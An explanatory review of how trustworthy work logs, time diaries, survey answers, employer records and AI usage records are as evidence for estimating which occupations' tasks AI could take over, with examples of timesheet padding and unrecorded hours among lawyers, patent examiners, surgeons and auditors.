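# How trustworthy are work logs and AI usage records as evidence of AI task exposure?

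## What are work logs, AI usage records and task exposure?

Task exposure is the degree to which artificial intelligence (AI) could do, or speed up, the tasks that make up an occupation. Economists, governments and AI companies estimate it to work out which jobs AI is likely to change. They use evidence about what people do at work and for how long, and about what people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to do. Much of this evidence comes from records kept for other purposes, such as billing clients or running a chatbot, which researchers then reuse. How trustworthy an exposure estimate is depends a good deal on how well those records suit their new use.

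### The kinds of record

| Record | Who makes it | Usual purpose | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work log (timesheet, billing record, time on a project ticket) | The worker | Pay, billing, project control | Hours, by client, project or cost code |
| Time diary | A survey respondent, going through one day in order | Official statistics, research | Minutes per activity, adding up to 24 hours |
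| Recall estimate | A survey respondent, answering a question such as "How many hours did you work last week?" | Official statistics, research | Hours, or people who answer yes |
| Activity trace | Software on a device or an employer's network | Security, technical support, supervision | Events such as log-ins, keystrokes and open windows |
| AI usage record | The provider of an AI system | Running the service and, lately, research | Messages, conversations, sessions or accounts |

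A record's gaps tend to follow from its purpose. A law firm keeps timesheets to bill clients, so they may omit hours that the firm can't bill. Activity traces have the great advantage of not relying on the worker's memory or honesty, but a spreadsheet left open for forty minutes could mean analysis or a lunch break. Time diaries, unlike the other records, have a fixed total, so a respondent who adds an hour of work has to take it from sleep, travel or something else.

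Surveys of AI use count as recall estimates because they rely on workers' own answers. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed US workers about individual tasks. They showed each worker the ten most important activities in their occupation, asked which ones they do, and then asked which of those generative AI regularly helps with. In May 2026, 45% of workers said they used generative AI for their job. Bick and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound because people may not notice AI built into other software.

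AI usage records are the newest kind of record. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google made one from 14.65 million interactions with its Gemini models over two weeks in April 2026. Software removed personal details, separated work from non-work, summarised each interaction and discarded the full text. It then grouped similar summaries into clusters, dropped any cluster with fewer than ten users, and matched the rest to official lists of occupations, work tasks and household activities. The resulting record counts interactions by subject. It doesn't show whether users finished the task or saved any time, and it doesn't include people who don't use AI.

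Providers also count different units. For *Work at the Frontier*, OpenAI classified individual messages. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study of conversations with Claude, counted conversations, then repeated the count by account and found little difference across occupational groups. But the choice of unit can matter much more. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of US firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said in November that they used generative AI for work. These figures can both be right, because a large firm counts once however many people it employs, and an employee can use ChatGPT at a firm that reports no adoption.

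### O*NET and its levels

Chat transcripts and timesheet hours don't come labelled with official tasks, so most researchers match them to tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. O*NET's *Task Statements* file holds 18,838 tasks, each belonging to exactly one occupation. O*NET also links tasks to broader detailed work activities, which several occupations can share. Bick and colleagues count 2,040 of these activities, while O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* file lists 2,087. They fall into 332 intermediate work activities, and those into 41 generalized ones, according to *Working with AI* (2025), a study of Microsoft Copilot conversations.

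*Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) gives an example of how a task fits into broader categories of activity. The task "Compile financial data to prepare quarterly budget reports" falls under the detailed activity "Prepare financial documents, reports, or budgets", which falls under the generalized activity "Documenting/Recording Information".

Records are easier to match to higher-level descriptions of work, but those matches are less informative. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the detailed activity "Execute sales or other financial transactions", which covers both a casino cage worker who cashes checks for patrons and an online merchant who emails confirmations of sale. The casino worker does the job across a counter and the merchant does it entirely on a computer, so a single judgment about whether AI could speed up the activity will be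 wrong for one of them.

O*NET also includes ratings of each task's importance, relevance and frequency. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3; the rest are "supplemental". According to O*NET's *What's New?* (2026), the data behind the ratings come from workers in those jobs and from occupational experts. So the reference list that researchers use to classify other people's records depends partly on workers' judgements of their own work.

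### Exposure, use, adoption and displacement

Data entry keyers read source documents and type the contents into a computer system. Their theoretical exposure is a judgement about what AI could do with those tasks, whether or not anyone has tried. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, puts theoretical exposure at 90% for office and administrative occupations as a group, which includes keyers.

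Use means the AI activity that appears in the records. Anthropic's own measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if it is feasible for AI and appears often enough in work-related Claude use. Data entry keyers score 67% on it. Adoption means whether people use AI. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 26.7% of data entry keyers said they used generative AI at work. Displacement would mean that keyers lost jobs or hours because AI took over the typing, which none of these percentages measures.

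The 67% is a share of the occupation's tasks, weighted by time, while the 26.7% is a share of its workers, so the two figures don't contradict each other. An employer could send every incoming form through Claude automatically while no keyer opened a chatbot. Use would then be high and adoption zero, and displacement might be under way. If every keyer instead used AI only to polish one email a week, adoption would be 100% and nobody would be displaced. The two measures are just as distinct for computer programmers, although the figures happen to be close, at 75% and 81.2%.

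A job may survive even when AI replaces the worker on some task. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, which reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults, makes this point about its own evidence of substitution. Anthropic found no systematic increase since late 2022 in the unemployment gap between the most exposed quarter of workers and those with no observed exposure.

### The 2023 rubric

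Many theoretical exposure scores go back to a rubric by Eloundou and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. The rubric scores each task on whether access to a large language model would cut the time it takes by at least half, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice or care about. A task scores 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if somebody would first have to build extra software on top of the model, and 0 otherwise. The resulting measure is called β (beta).

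An occupation's β is a weighted average of its task scores, in which core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones. If an occupation has three core tasks that score 1, 0.5 and 0, and one supplemental task that scores 1, its β is (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 7, or about 0.57. On this basis, Eloundou and colleagues estimated that 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed.

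The researchers, contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and an early version of GPT-4 assigned the scores by judgement, without timing anyone doing the tasks. The human raters and GPT-4 gave matching β labels 65.6% of the time. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and note that the raters came from a narrow range of occupations.

The half point for tasks that need extra software strongly affects exposure scores. By the human ratings, the average occupation scores 0.14 if these tasks get no credit, 0.30 if they get half, and 0.46 if they get full credit. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, built a newer index with seven open-weight models and found that it disagreed with the 2023 labels mostly on these tasks. They argue that no data can settle how much credit the tasks deserve. That seems right, so any headline exposure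 figure depends partly on convention.

The scores are also old, though researchers still use them. Raters using the rubric had to consider the models then available through ChatGPT, which belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, and a task that depended on reading an image could score 0.5 at most. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (November 2026), a study of working conditions, uses the GPT-4-rated β as its main measure, and Anthropic bases observed exposure partly on β. Rerunning the rubric with newer models does not give a reliable update. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt with ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 as raters, in which average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models.

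The scores still have some value. Bick and colleagues found that β accounts for about 40% of the variation in adoption between occupations. A more generous version, which gives full credit to tasks that need extra software, accounts for about half. But that version predicts that 56.1% of data entry keyers would use AI, roughly twice the share who said they did.

### From record to forecast

A forecast of job loss is built in steps, from a record to a task category, a task weight, an occupation score, a labour-market estimate and then the forecast. For example, if somebody gives Claude a stack of invoices and asks for a table, the conversation is the record. A classifier, itself a language model, matches the conversation to an O*NET task. That might be the data entry keyers' task of reading source documents and entering data, although the user may be a shop owner.

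The task then needs a weight, meaning the share of a keyer's working time that it takes up. Eloundou and colleagues only distinguish core from supplemental tasks. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to estimate the time, and Mouchel and colleagues use shares derived from O*NET's survey answers on relevance and frequency. Whatever the source of the weights, the next step is the same sum:

occupation score = Σ (task weight × task score), with the weights in each occupation adding up to 1.

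Wrong weights will therefore distort an occupation's score even where every task score is right.

Researchers relate exposure scores to the labour market by comparing what has happened to high-scoring and low-scoring occupations. Anthropic compared unemployment this way and estimated that the comparison could detect a difference of about one percentage point. It also compared its scores with the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed exposure. The agreement is slight, and it is between two sets of expectations, because the outcomes are not yet known.

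Bick and colleagues calculate the economy's productivity gain by multiplying three factors for each task and adding up the results: the task's share of all work, the share of workers who use AI for it, and the productivity gain those users get. If a task makes up 10% of work, 30% of the people who do it use AI, and those users become 50% more productive, the task contributes 1.5%. If a survey overstates adoption as 45%, the contribution rises to 2.25%, so the result is overstated by the same proportion as adoption. If two of the factors are each overstated by half, the result is 2.25 times its true value.

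### Three kinds of error

Random error makes some records too high and others too low, so averaging more records reduces it. If single timesheets miss the true hours by about 5 hours in either direction, the average of 100 independent timesheets will typically be off by about half an hour, and the average of 10,000 by about three minutes. But when a noisy occupation score is used to explain an outcome such as unemployment, the noise makes the relationship look weaker than it is. If half the variation in the scores is noise, the estimated effect will be half its true size. Adding records for each occupation will fix this, but adding more occupations will not.

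Constant bias shifts every record by the same amount. If all workers add two extra hours to their weekly timesheets, the average will be two hours too high, whether it comes from 10,000 timesheets or 10 million. The bias doesn't affect differences between groups or years, because the two hours cancel when an analyst subtracts one average from another.

The most damaging error is correlated with the quantity being measured. Suppose people who spend 10 hours a week on reports log 10, those who spend 20 log 24, and those who spend 30 log 38. The true gap between the lightest and heaviest report writers is 20 hours, but the logged gap is 28. Subtracting the same number of hours from every log would leave that gap unchanged, and a larger sample would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure.

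AI usage records are large enough to make random error in broad totals negligible. With a million independent interactions, the standard error on any percentage share is at most 0.05 percentage points. The other two kinds of error do not shrink as the records grow. Mouchel and colleagues point out that legal professionals rely on specialised AI services, so Claude's records probably understate AI use in law. If the firms that use AI most are also the most likely to buy a specialised product, the records understate use most where it is heaviest. Collecting twice as many Claude conversations would not increase the share that comes from those firms.

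## How accurate are people's own records of their working hours?

Official figures on working time come mostly from people's estimates from memory. The main US source is the Current Population Survey (CPS), a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. Its interviewers ask how many hours people usually work and how many they worked last week. Researchers have checked answers like these against time diaries, employers' records and recording software. These sources also contain errors, so when two records disagree, it often isn't clear which is wrong.

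### Do people who report long weeks exaggerate?

*The overestimated workweek?* (Robinson and Bostrom, 1994) compared people's estimates of their weekly hours with time diaries the same people filled in for one day. According to the diaries, those who estimated 50 hours or more tended to have worked less than they had estimated, and those who estimated short weeks tended to have worked more. *The overestimated workweek revisited* (Robinson, Martin and colleagues, 2011) summarized the pattern as "The greater the estimate, the greater the overestimate". It also reported that the average gap between estimate and diary grew from 1.3 hours a week in 1965 to 6.2 in 1985, then fell to 2.4 in 2003–07. Government Executive (2012) reported that people who claim to work 75 hours a week actually work about 50.

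Jacobs (1998), in *Measuring time at work*, replied that purely random mistakes would produce the same pattern, through an effect called regression to the mean. A small example shows why. Suppose that 300 people work 30 hours a week, 300 work 40 and 300 work 50. In each group, 100 people report ten hours too few, 100 report the right number and 100 report ten too many. An analyst who has perfect diaries for all 900, and who sorts them by the hours they reported, will get this result:

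| Reported hours | People | Average true hours | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 30 | −10 |
| 30 | 200 | 35 | −5 |
| 40 | 300 | 40 | 0 |
| 50 | 200 | 45 | +5 |
| 60 | 100 | 50 | +10 |

Nobody in the example works 60 hours, so everyone who reports 60 is a 50-hour worker who guessed high, and everyone who reports 20 is likewise a 30-hour worker who guessed low. People who report longer weeks therefore appear to overstate their hours more, even though 50-hour workers are no more prone to exaggerate than 30-hour workers.

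Whichever measure an analyst uses to pick out people with long workweeks will tend to look too high. Jacobs demonstrated this with a 1992 survey of 3,059 employed Americans, who reported their weekly hours and also told interviewers when they typically left for work, when they got home and how long they commuted. Those times gave a second, calculated workweek for each person. Workers who reported 60 hours or more averaged 64.8 reported hours and 62.2 calculated hours, so they seem to have overstated their hours. But workers whose calculated week was 60 hours or more averaged 69.8 calculated hours and only 58.5 reported hours, so they seem to have understated theirs.

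The calculated week is an imperfect check. It includes lunch and other breaks, leaves out work done at home, and depends on what respondents regard as a typical day. Sundstrom (1999), in *The Overworked American or the Overestimated Workweek?*, pointed out that workers may dismiss days when they left early as atypical.

Jacobs's argument also doesn't explain why estimates exceed diaries for the workforce as a whole, because random mistakes cancel out in an overall average (in the example, reported and true hours both average 40). Robinson and colleagues similarly argue that a statistical artefact would be unlikely to have grown so much between 1965 and 1985. They seem to be right about the average gap, but this doesn't support the claim about people with long weeks.

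### How the question changes the answer

The American Time Use Survey (ATUS), which began in 2003, allowed a much larger test. Its interviewers phone people from households that finished the CPS two to five months earlier and ask what they did the previous day, activity by activity. They also ask about usual working hours, so researchers can compare each person's diary with answers to three questions about hours.

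Frazis and Stewart (2014), in *Is the workweek really overestimated?*, used these data to settle a conflict. Their own earlier article, from 2004, had found that people overstate their usual hours but report last week's hours correctly. Robinson and colleagues then analysed the same survey and found gaps of around three hours for all three questions. Frazis and Stewart showed that this later result couldn't be right. In one comparison of full-time workers, the average was 43.9 hours for women, 46.7 for men and 43.5 for everyone, which would require the share of men to be minus 14%. When they reran the analysis for workers aged 18 to 64, the answer depended heavily on the question:

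| Question | Reported hours | Diary hours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual hours, asked in the ATUS | 41.2 | 37.5 | +3.7 |
| Usual hours, asked in the CPS | 40.4 | 38.4 | +2.0 |
| Hours last week, asked in the CPS | 39.7 | 39.5 | +0.2 |
| The same, using only diaries from CPS reference weeks | 39.7 | 40.7 | −0.9 |

(The gaps were calculated from unrounded figures.) The last row is the fairest test of the CPS, whose questions refer to one week in each month. The survey's designers chose that week to avoid holidays, and people work about 1.5 hours more in it than in other weeks.

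Current Population Survey (CPS) interviewers ask people about their usual hours, then about time off and extra hours last week, before asking for last week's total. The question about usual hours gives people less help, and they may answer with their most common week. Someone who works 40 hours most weeks but occasionally takes a day off would then say 40, although their average is lower. Practice also affects the answers. People answering for themselves in their first CPS interview report 1.1 hours more, on average, than those in their eighth.

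A careful sequence of questions can get the average right to within an hour, but accuracy can still differ between groups. In the reference weeks, women's answers matched their diaries almost exactly, while men's were 1.7 hours too low.

Frazis and Stewart also worked out what the pattern among people with long weeks can prove. If a worker's report equals true hours plus an error, then

covariance(report, error) = covariance(true hours, error) + variance(error).

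The variance of the errors is positive whenever people make mistakes, so errors will rise with reported hours unless people who truly work long weeks strongly understate their hours. In the example of 900 workers, the covariance between true hours and error is zero, and half of every extra reported hour is still error. The claim about 75-hour weeks is therefore evidence only about people who say they work 75 hours, not about people who actually do.

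Breaking the week into days seems to lower people's estimates of their working hours. In a French survey of 1998–99, workers estimated their weekly hours, kept a diary for one day, and marked their start and finish times on a grid for seven days. *Measuring the complexity of hours at work* (Robinson, Chenu and Alvarez, 2002) reports averages of 39.4 hours for the estimate, 37.1 for the grid and 35.8 for the diary. Part of the gap may come from different ideas of what counts as work, because interviewers told people to leave meals, breaks and commuting out of the grid. But weekly hours are also hard to add up, since only 27% of full-time workers had a regular week, meaning 35 to 44 hours from Monday to Friday with no nights or weekends. Americans usually answer the weekly question in under ten seconds, according to the same article.

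### Employers' figures

An employer's record doesn't depend on the worker's memory, but it may not measure the hours people work. In one of the first large comparisons, Mellow and Sider (1983) used a January 1977 supplement to the Current Population Survey in which respondents gave their employers' names and addresses. They matched workers' answers to those of their employers and found that workers reported 3.9% more hours on average than their employers did, with a difference of 11% among managers and professionals.

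The 11% may not be exaggeration, because employers often record a standard week for salaried staff. A manager with a 40-hour contract who works 44 hours and reports 44 will appear to overstate by 10%. Employers' records are probably more accurate in workplaces that pay by the hour. Jacobs describes a study by Rodgers and others of one manufacturing company with mostly full-time, unionised workers. Workers' reports correlated with company records at 0.61 for last week's hours and 0.72 for annual hours, and workers didn't exaggerate on average.

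In a much larger comparison, *Measuring working hours in the Norwegian Labour Force Survey* (Villund, 2009) linked 153,260 survey records from 2004–07 to a government register in which employers had entered the contractual hours for the same jobs. The average was 34.38 hours in the survey and 33.29 in the register, a gap of 3.3%. The survey average was 0.7 hours above the register for people with the same hours every week, but 6.2 hours above it, or nearly 20%, for people with no agreed hours. Villund's calculations assume that the register is correct. This is reasonable for fixed contracts but doubtful for jobs with no agreed hours, because the employer has no obvious number to enter.

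The Norwegian data also show the opposite of Robinson and Bostrom's pattern. Workers whose registered week was longer than the standard 37.5 hours reported 1.5 hours less than the register, and those with shorter registered weeks reported 2.6 hours more. Regression to the mean would produce this result, because Villund sorted the jobs by the employers' figures.

Both Norwegian sources describe agreed hours, so comparing them tests whether people know their contracts, not whether they know how long they worked. The difference between agreed and worked hours is probably important for teachers. Villund cites a British comparison in which teachers reported basic hours 20% above their employers' figures, and professionals as a group reported more than 10% above. Norwegian teaching professionals reported only 0.7 hours more than the register. British teachers may have counted marking and preparation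 that their employers left out, though the two countries' surveys also differ in other ways.

Sundstrom compared the CPS with a US series based on employers' payrolls. The CPS average was one or two hours higher until about 1970 and four to five hours higher by 1990. The gap still grew when Sundstrom restricted the CPS sample to the kinds of workers in the payroll series and counted second jobs separately. Sundstrom concluded that people had come to overestimate their hours more. But the payroll series counts only the hours that employers pay for, so a rise in unpaid overtime would also widen the gap. IZA World of Labor's *The importance and challenges of measuring work hours* concludes that research explains why the official US series differ in level but only partly explains why their trends differ.

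Overstatement that varies with education is more worrying for estimates of AI exposure, because it would bias a comparison of, say, lawyers with cleaners. In diary data from 1985, Sundstrom found that more educated workers overstated their hours by more than less educated workers did. Unrecorded overtime can't easily explain this, because a diary includes work done at home. Jacobs found a difference in the same direction using the calculated workweek, though that measure leaves out work at home.

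### Answers that contradict each other

Researchers can also check the CPS against itself. Participants give four monthly interviews, drop out for eight months, and then give four more. Every March, interviewers also ask how many weeks people worked in the previous calendar year, and many respondents have already described their work in several months of that year. Borjas and Hamermesh (2024), in *The Mismeasurement of Work Time*, looked for contradictions among people aged 25 to 59. If somebody was out of work in one monthly interview and later claimed to have worked more than 48 weeks that year, the two answers can't both be right. (The test assumes that a person's status in one week held for the whole month, but relaxing this made little difference.)

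About 8% of people contradicted themselves about how many weeks they had worked. Among those who had been employed at all four earlier interviews, the rate was 1.2% for men and 2.4% for women, but it exceeded 50% for people who had moved in and out of work. More than 20% gave conflicting answers about whether they usually worked full time.

Errors come from missing answers as well as bad memory. When people don't answer the March questions, statisticians can fill in the whole record from a similar respondent, and by 2018 more than a fifth of March records had been filled in this way. Errors also became more common. Among men, the rate of contradictions on weeks worked rose from below 4% in 1978 to above 8% in 2018. This increase distorts trends. After correcting for the errors and the filled-in records, Borjas and Hamermesh found that the gender wage gap had narrowed by about four percentage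 points more than the usual figures imply.

Errors in recalled hours may also be related to pay. In *Labor Supply Elasticities*, Barrett and Hamermesh compared recalled usual hours with the same people's ATUS diaries. The recalled hours made people seem more responsive to wages than the diaries did, and they argue that wage differences themselves affect how people recall their hours.

### Diaries against cameras

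Several of these comparisons treat the diary as the truth. In *CAPTURE24*, Gershuny, Harms and colleagues (2017) tested that assumption with volunteers in Oxfordshire. For one day, the volunteers kept a standard paper diary in ten-minute slots and wore a camera that took a picture every 20 to 30 seconds. They later went through the pictures with an interviewer. A single coder classified all the diaries first and the pictures about four months later, and could not link the two. This produced 131 usable pairs of diary and camera records.

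The diaries and the cameras gave similar group averages. People spent an average of 178.5 minutes a day on their main job according to the diaries and 183.4 according to the cameras. Across the 31 activities that took less time than work and sleep, the correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.975. Eating matched least well, at 72 minutes in the diaries and 54 in the pictures, largely because people eat while doing other things and the coder had to decide which activity was the main one.

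Individuals' diaries were sometimes much less accurate than the averages. Time spent on computing outside the main job averaged 38 minutes in the diaries and 39 in the pictures, but the correlation between individuals' diary and picture times was only 0.61.

For the main job, the correlation between individuals' diary and camera times was 0.986. This is very high, but it somewhat overstates the diaries' accuracy because many of the volunteers did no paid work that day, and zero is easy to record correctly. The published spread and correlation imply that the difference between one person's diary and camera times had a standard deviation of about 36 minutes, and the figure must be higher for those who worked. Work-related activities outside the main job were recorded much less accurately. Diaries showed 8.5 minutes of them, compared with 15.3 in the pictures, and the individual correlation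 was 0.35.

Diaries are probably less accurate in ordinary use than they were in this study. Almost three quarters of the participants had been to university, and all of them knew that a camera was recording the day they were writing down. The camera record also wasn't fully independent, since the coder relied on the participants' explanations where pictures were dark or ambiguous.

### Estimates of computer use

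People are much worse at estimating how long they use a computer. *Test–retest reliability and validity of self-reported duration of computer use at work* (IJmker, Leijssen and colleagues, 2008) compared 572 office workers' estimates of their daily computer use, given in bands such as four to six hours, with three months of data from recording software. Only 18% chose the right band. Another 51% were one band too high, 30% at least two bands too high, and about 1% too low. Of the 240 people who said they used their computer for six to eight hours a day, only one did so according to the software.

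Some of this discrepancy comes from how the software worked. It treated any gap of more than 30 seconds between keystrokes or mouse movements as a break, so it missed longer stretches of reading. It also averaged over every day with at least one second of activity, including days when a worker barely used the computer. But in earlier tests, its totals were within 10% of those from trained observation, so the software can't account for errors of two hours or more.

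A separate group of 81 employees answered the same question twice, two weeks apart, and 75% chose the same band both times. Repeating a question is a common way to check its quality, and this one would have passed fairly well even though most of its answers were wrong. Surveys about time spent using AI could also get consistent but wrong answers.

People who reported more computer use did tend to use their computers more. The software recorded at least four hours of use for 4% of those who reported two to four hours, 19% of those who reported four to six, and 39% of those who reported six to eight.

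### Averages, rankings and single days

Recall estimates are accurate enough for most purposes when averaged over many workers with regular hours. In the Norwegian data, the difference between survey and register hours had a standard deviation of 6.1 hours for a single job. Averaging 100 jobs would cut the random error to about 0.6 hours but leave a bias of about an hour. Among people with no agreed hours, the bias was almost six times as large, so a study of freelancers or casual staff would need diaries or a daily grid.

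Rankings of occupations by reported hours are reliable only where the differences are large. On the least favourable reading of the 1977 comparison, employers were right and workers were wrong. Professionals who work 40 hours and overstate by 11% would then report 44.4 hours, the same as workers who work 42.7 hours and overstate by the average 3.9%. Two occupations whose reported weeks are within about three hours of each other could therefore be in the wrong order, but two that differ by ten hours would still be in the right order.

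A diary that a worker fills in during the day is the most accurate self-report of that day, but even it can be wrong about total working time by half an hour or more. The parts of a day are harder to estimate than the total. An accountant can work out the length of a workday from its start and finish times, but has no similar reference point for the hours spent reconciling invoices. Robinson and colleagues cite a US study in which people both estimated their time on nine household tasks and kept diaries. Men estimated 23 hours a week and recorded 10, while women estimated 32 and recorded 17.

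## When are logged hours padded, left out or rounded?

People have little to gain from misreporting their working hours in a survey, but they often have a reason to on a timesheet, because employers and clients use the totals to set fees, bonuses and performance ratings. If errors reliably followed these incentives, logged hours would be too high where hours bring in money and too low where a budget or a legal limit applies, and an analyst could at least predict which occupations' logs run high or low. Incentives predict left-out hours fairly well. The evidence for padding is weaker, and much of the extra time seems to come from a small minority of workers.

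### Lawyers' bills

*How Widespread Is Unethical Billing?* (Ross, 2007) describes three national surveys of US lawyers who work for outside clients. In the latest, 82% said they billed mainly by time. More than half of the lawyers admitted that they sometimes did unnecessary work to increase their billable hours, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyers Admit to Inflating Bills*. Two-thirds knew of specific cases of padding, which means billing for work that nobody did.

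Neither figure measures how many hours lawyers pad. Dozens of the lawyers who know of a case could be thinking of the same colleague. Unnecessary work also takes real time, so a lawyer who spends six hours on a memo that needed four, and logs six, has kept an accurate timesheet. But anyone who uses that timesheet to estimate how long such memos need to take will overestimate.

Invoices give slightly stronger evidence. Two companies that help businesses manage legal costs examined invoices from about 100 clients, according to Ethics Alarms' *Oh Great, 21% of Lawyers Are Stealing From Their Clients* (2017). They concluded that 21% of lawyers had rounded their time up to the next half hour or hour in 2015. Most firms bill in six-minute units, according to the law firm Mahany Ertl, so a ten-minute call should be billed as 12 minutes. Rounding it up to half an hour adds another 18 minutes. But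 the 21% figure doesn't measure how many hours these lawyers added.

Bills can also leave out hours that lawyers worked, because partners often cut a draft bill before the client sees it. In Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Billing Efficiency and Write Downs* (2023), 41% of partners rated it "extremely important" to reduce the hours that lawyers work but don't bill. A final bill may reflect both an associate's padding and a partner's cut, and readers can't tell from the total which is larger.

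### Patent examiners' timesheets

The US Patent and Trademark Office offers a better test of padding because its examiners claim hours on a timesheet and leave digital traces as they work. After one examiner falsely claimed at least 730 hours in a year, the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General checked almost all the others. Its *Analysis of Patent Examiners' Time and Attendance* (2016) compared the hours claimed by 8,399 examiners over 15 months with records from building turnstiles, remote connections to the office network and computer log-ins. It counted only activities that require a computer and found no supporting record for 288,479 hours, or about 2% of the total.

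Just under 5% of the examiners, 415 people, accounted for 43% of the unsupported hours. Each had no support for at least a tenth of the time they claimed. Most examiners had few unsupported hours, so cutting every timesheet by 2% would make most timesheets less accurate.

The 2% could be far too low. Examiners didn't have to swipe out during the day, so the investigators assumed that anyone who swiped in at 9 a.m. stayed until 10 p.m., or for as long as it took to cover the hours claimed. A stricter rule, based on each person's last computer activity, might have added 327,000 hours, raising the total to around 4%. The investigators also counted time with an open network connection as work, even if nobody touched the keyboard.

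During the study, 453 examiners who worked from home switched to routers that captured their log-ins more completely. The records supported about 99% of their time in the two months before the switch and 94% in the two months after. Unsupported time grew by an average of 19 minutes per person per day. The new routers are unlikely to have made people less honest, so the older records had probably hidden some unsupported time.

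But the method could only find overclaiming, so even random errors in daily entries would look like padding. The investigators capped each day's supported time at the hours claimed. Suppose an examiner claims eight hours on both Monday and Tuesday, but works ten on Monday and six on Tuesday. The two-day total is correct, yet the investigators would credit eight hours for Monday and six for Tuesday and report two unsupported hours.

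A missing digital record can also have an innocent explanation. Until February 2015, full-time teleworkers could work without logging in. *IG Report* (Crouch, 2016) quotes the patent office's reply that "there may be many reasons for the lack of a digital footprint", and IPWatchdog (2016) argued that the whole analysis lacked a sound statistical basis. That criticism is too broad, because comparing the periods before and after the new routers is informative even if the total is uncertain.

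The unsupported hours partly fit the incentives. Overtime made up 28.5% of them, which is probably well above its share of all hours, and they peaked in the months after quarterly production deadlines, when examiners had less need to hurry. However, once the investigators allowed for grade, technical field and time of year, neither performance ratings nor length of service predicted which examiners had unsupported hours.

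The examiners' targets suggest that a log can also record the time allowed for a task instead of the time spent on it. The office sets a number of hours for each application. It last set these goals by technical field in 1976, before computers sped up the searches, though it has since added time. The inspector general's office gives the example of an examiner who completes five applications in 82 hours when the goal allows 20 hours each. The examiner can claim 100 hours, collect overtime and still get a good rating. If a tool made this work faster, the hours on the timesheet would not change. But the allowance can also be too short. In a separate government survey, an estimated 70% of examiners said they had less time than a thorough examination needs.

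### Surgeons' estimates

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, pays for an operation partly according to how long it usually takes. A committee of the American Medical Association gets these times by surveying doctors who perform the operation. The doctors answer from memory rather than from work logs, but their estimates are a useful test of padding because a longer estimate generally means a higher fee.

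*Accuracy of Valuations of Surgical Procedures in the Medicare Fee Schedule* (Chan, Huynh and Studdert, 2019) compared the committee's time estimates with a registry that records the minutes from first incision to closure. In 108 reviews of common procedures, the estimates differed from the registry average by 18.5 minutes on average, or about 20%. The estimate was too short in 57 reviews, by an average of 23 minutes, and too long in 51, by an average of 14. With more weight given to more common procedures, the estimates were 3% too short overall, a difference that could be due to chance.

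The errors also favored some specialties over others. From 2011 to 2015, orthopedic surgeons received about $160 million more than they would have if payments had been based on the registry times, while cardiothoracic surgeons received $130 million less. Both groups gain from long estimates, so that incentive alone can't explain the difference.

Other researchers have found the expected bias towards times that are too long. *Estimating Surgical Procedure Times Using Anesthesia Billing Data and Operating Room Records* used 3.0 million recorded times to estimate how long 921 procedures take, and its estimates were shorter than Medicare's. Reid, Yu and colleagues (2025) used both the surgical registry and anesthesia claims in *Surgical Procedure Time Comparisons*, and concluded that Medicare's times are too long on average.

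The studies may disagree partly because they use different averages. Chan and colleagues mainly used means, while the study of 921 procedures used medians. If five operations take 60, 60, 60, 60 and 160 minutes, the mean is 80 and the median is 60, so a surgeon's estimate of 80 minutes matches the mean but is a third higher than the median. The mean is the right choice for adding up total working time. The studies also cover different procedures. Medicare's times are probably somewhat too long, since two independent sources agree in the 2025 comparison, but the size of the bias is still in dispute.

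For 2026, Medicare's administrators cut the work values of about 7,700 procedures and tests by 2.5%, partly because they believe that the surveys overstate time, as *Doing more for less* explains. The American College of Surgeons, which represents surgeons affected by the cut, replied that operating times rose by 3.1% between 2019 and 2023. That is good evidence against the claim that surgeons have become faster, but it doesn't show that the original estimates were right.

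The error is much larger for work after the operation. Medicare's fee includes follow-up visits whether or not they happen, so the payment isn't evidence that anyone did the work. According to RAND's *Medicare Surgical Payments Should Be Updated to Reflect Postoperative Care* (2020), Medicare pays for a visit after nearly all minor procedures, but only 4% of the minor procedures reviewed had one. After major procedures, surgeons provided 39% of the visits Medicare paid for.

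### Hours that auditors leave out

Auditors at accounting firms have a reason to log fewer hours than they work. Their firm budgets hours for each job, and going over the budget can make them look slow. They call leaving hours off the timesheet "eating time".

In a survey of Wisconsin accountants reported in *Underreporting Chargeable Time* (Akers and Eaton, 1998), 71% of the 224 respondents had left out some of the time they should have charged to clients in the previous year. Half of all respondents had left out between 1% and 9% of that time, and 7% had left out 15% or more. In earlier surveys, the share of accountants who left out time was 55%, 67% and 89%. In *Underreporting of Chargeable Time* (Akers and Eaton, 2003), which appears to use the same replies, women had left out 5.7% of their time on average and men 4.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. The average for the whole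 group works out at about 5%.

Respondents estimated this 5% from memory, and two-thirds of them disapproved of the behavior, so the figure may well be too low. Akers and Eaton cite a 1992 experiment by Ponemon in which participants left out more than 12% on average.

About 60% of the accountants thought that eating time, which means not recording hours they had worked, was likely to bring better evaluations. Few had been explicitly asked to do it, but almost a quarter had been asked implicitly. *Audit team time reporting* (Agoglia, Hatfield and Lambert, 2015) found that managers who had more to gain from a client tended to reward eating time with better evaluations and by choosing those staff for later jobs. Partners in the same situation didn't, which suggests that the pressure comes from middle management and not from the firm's owners.

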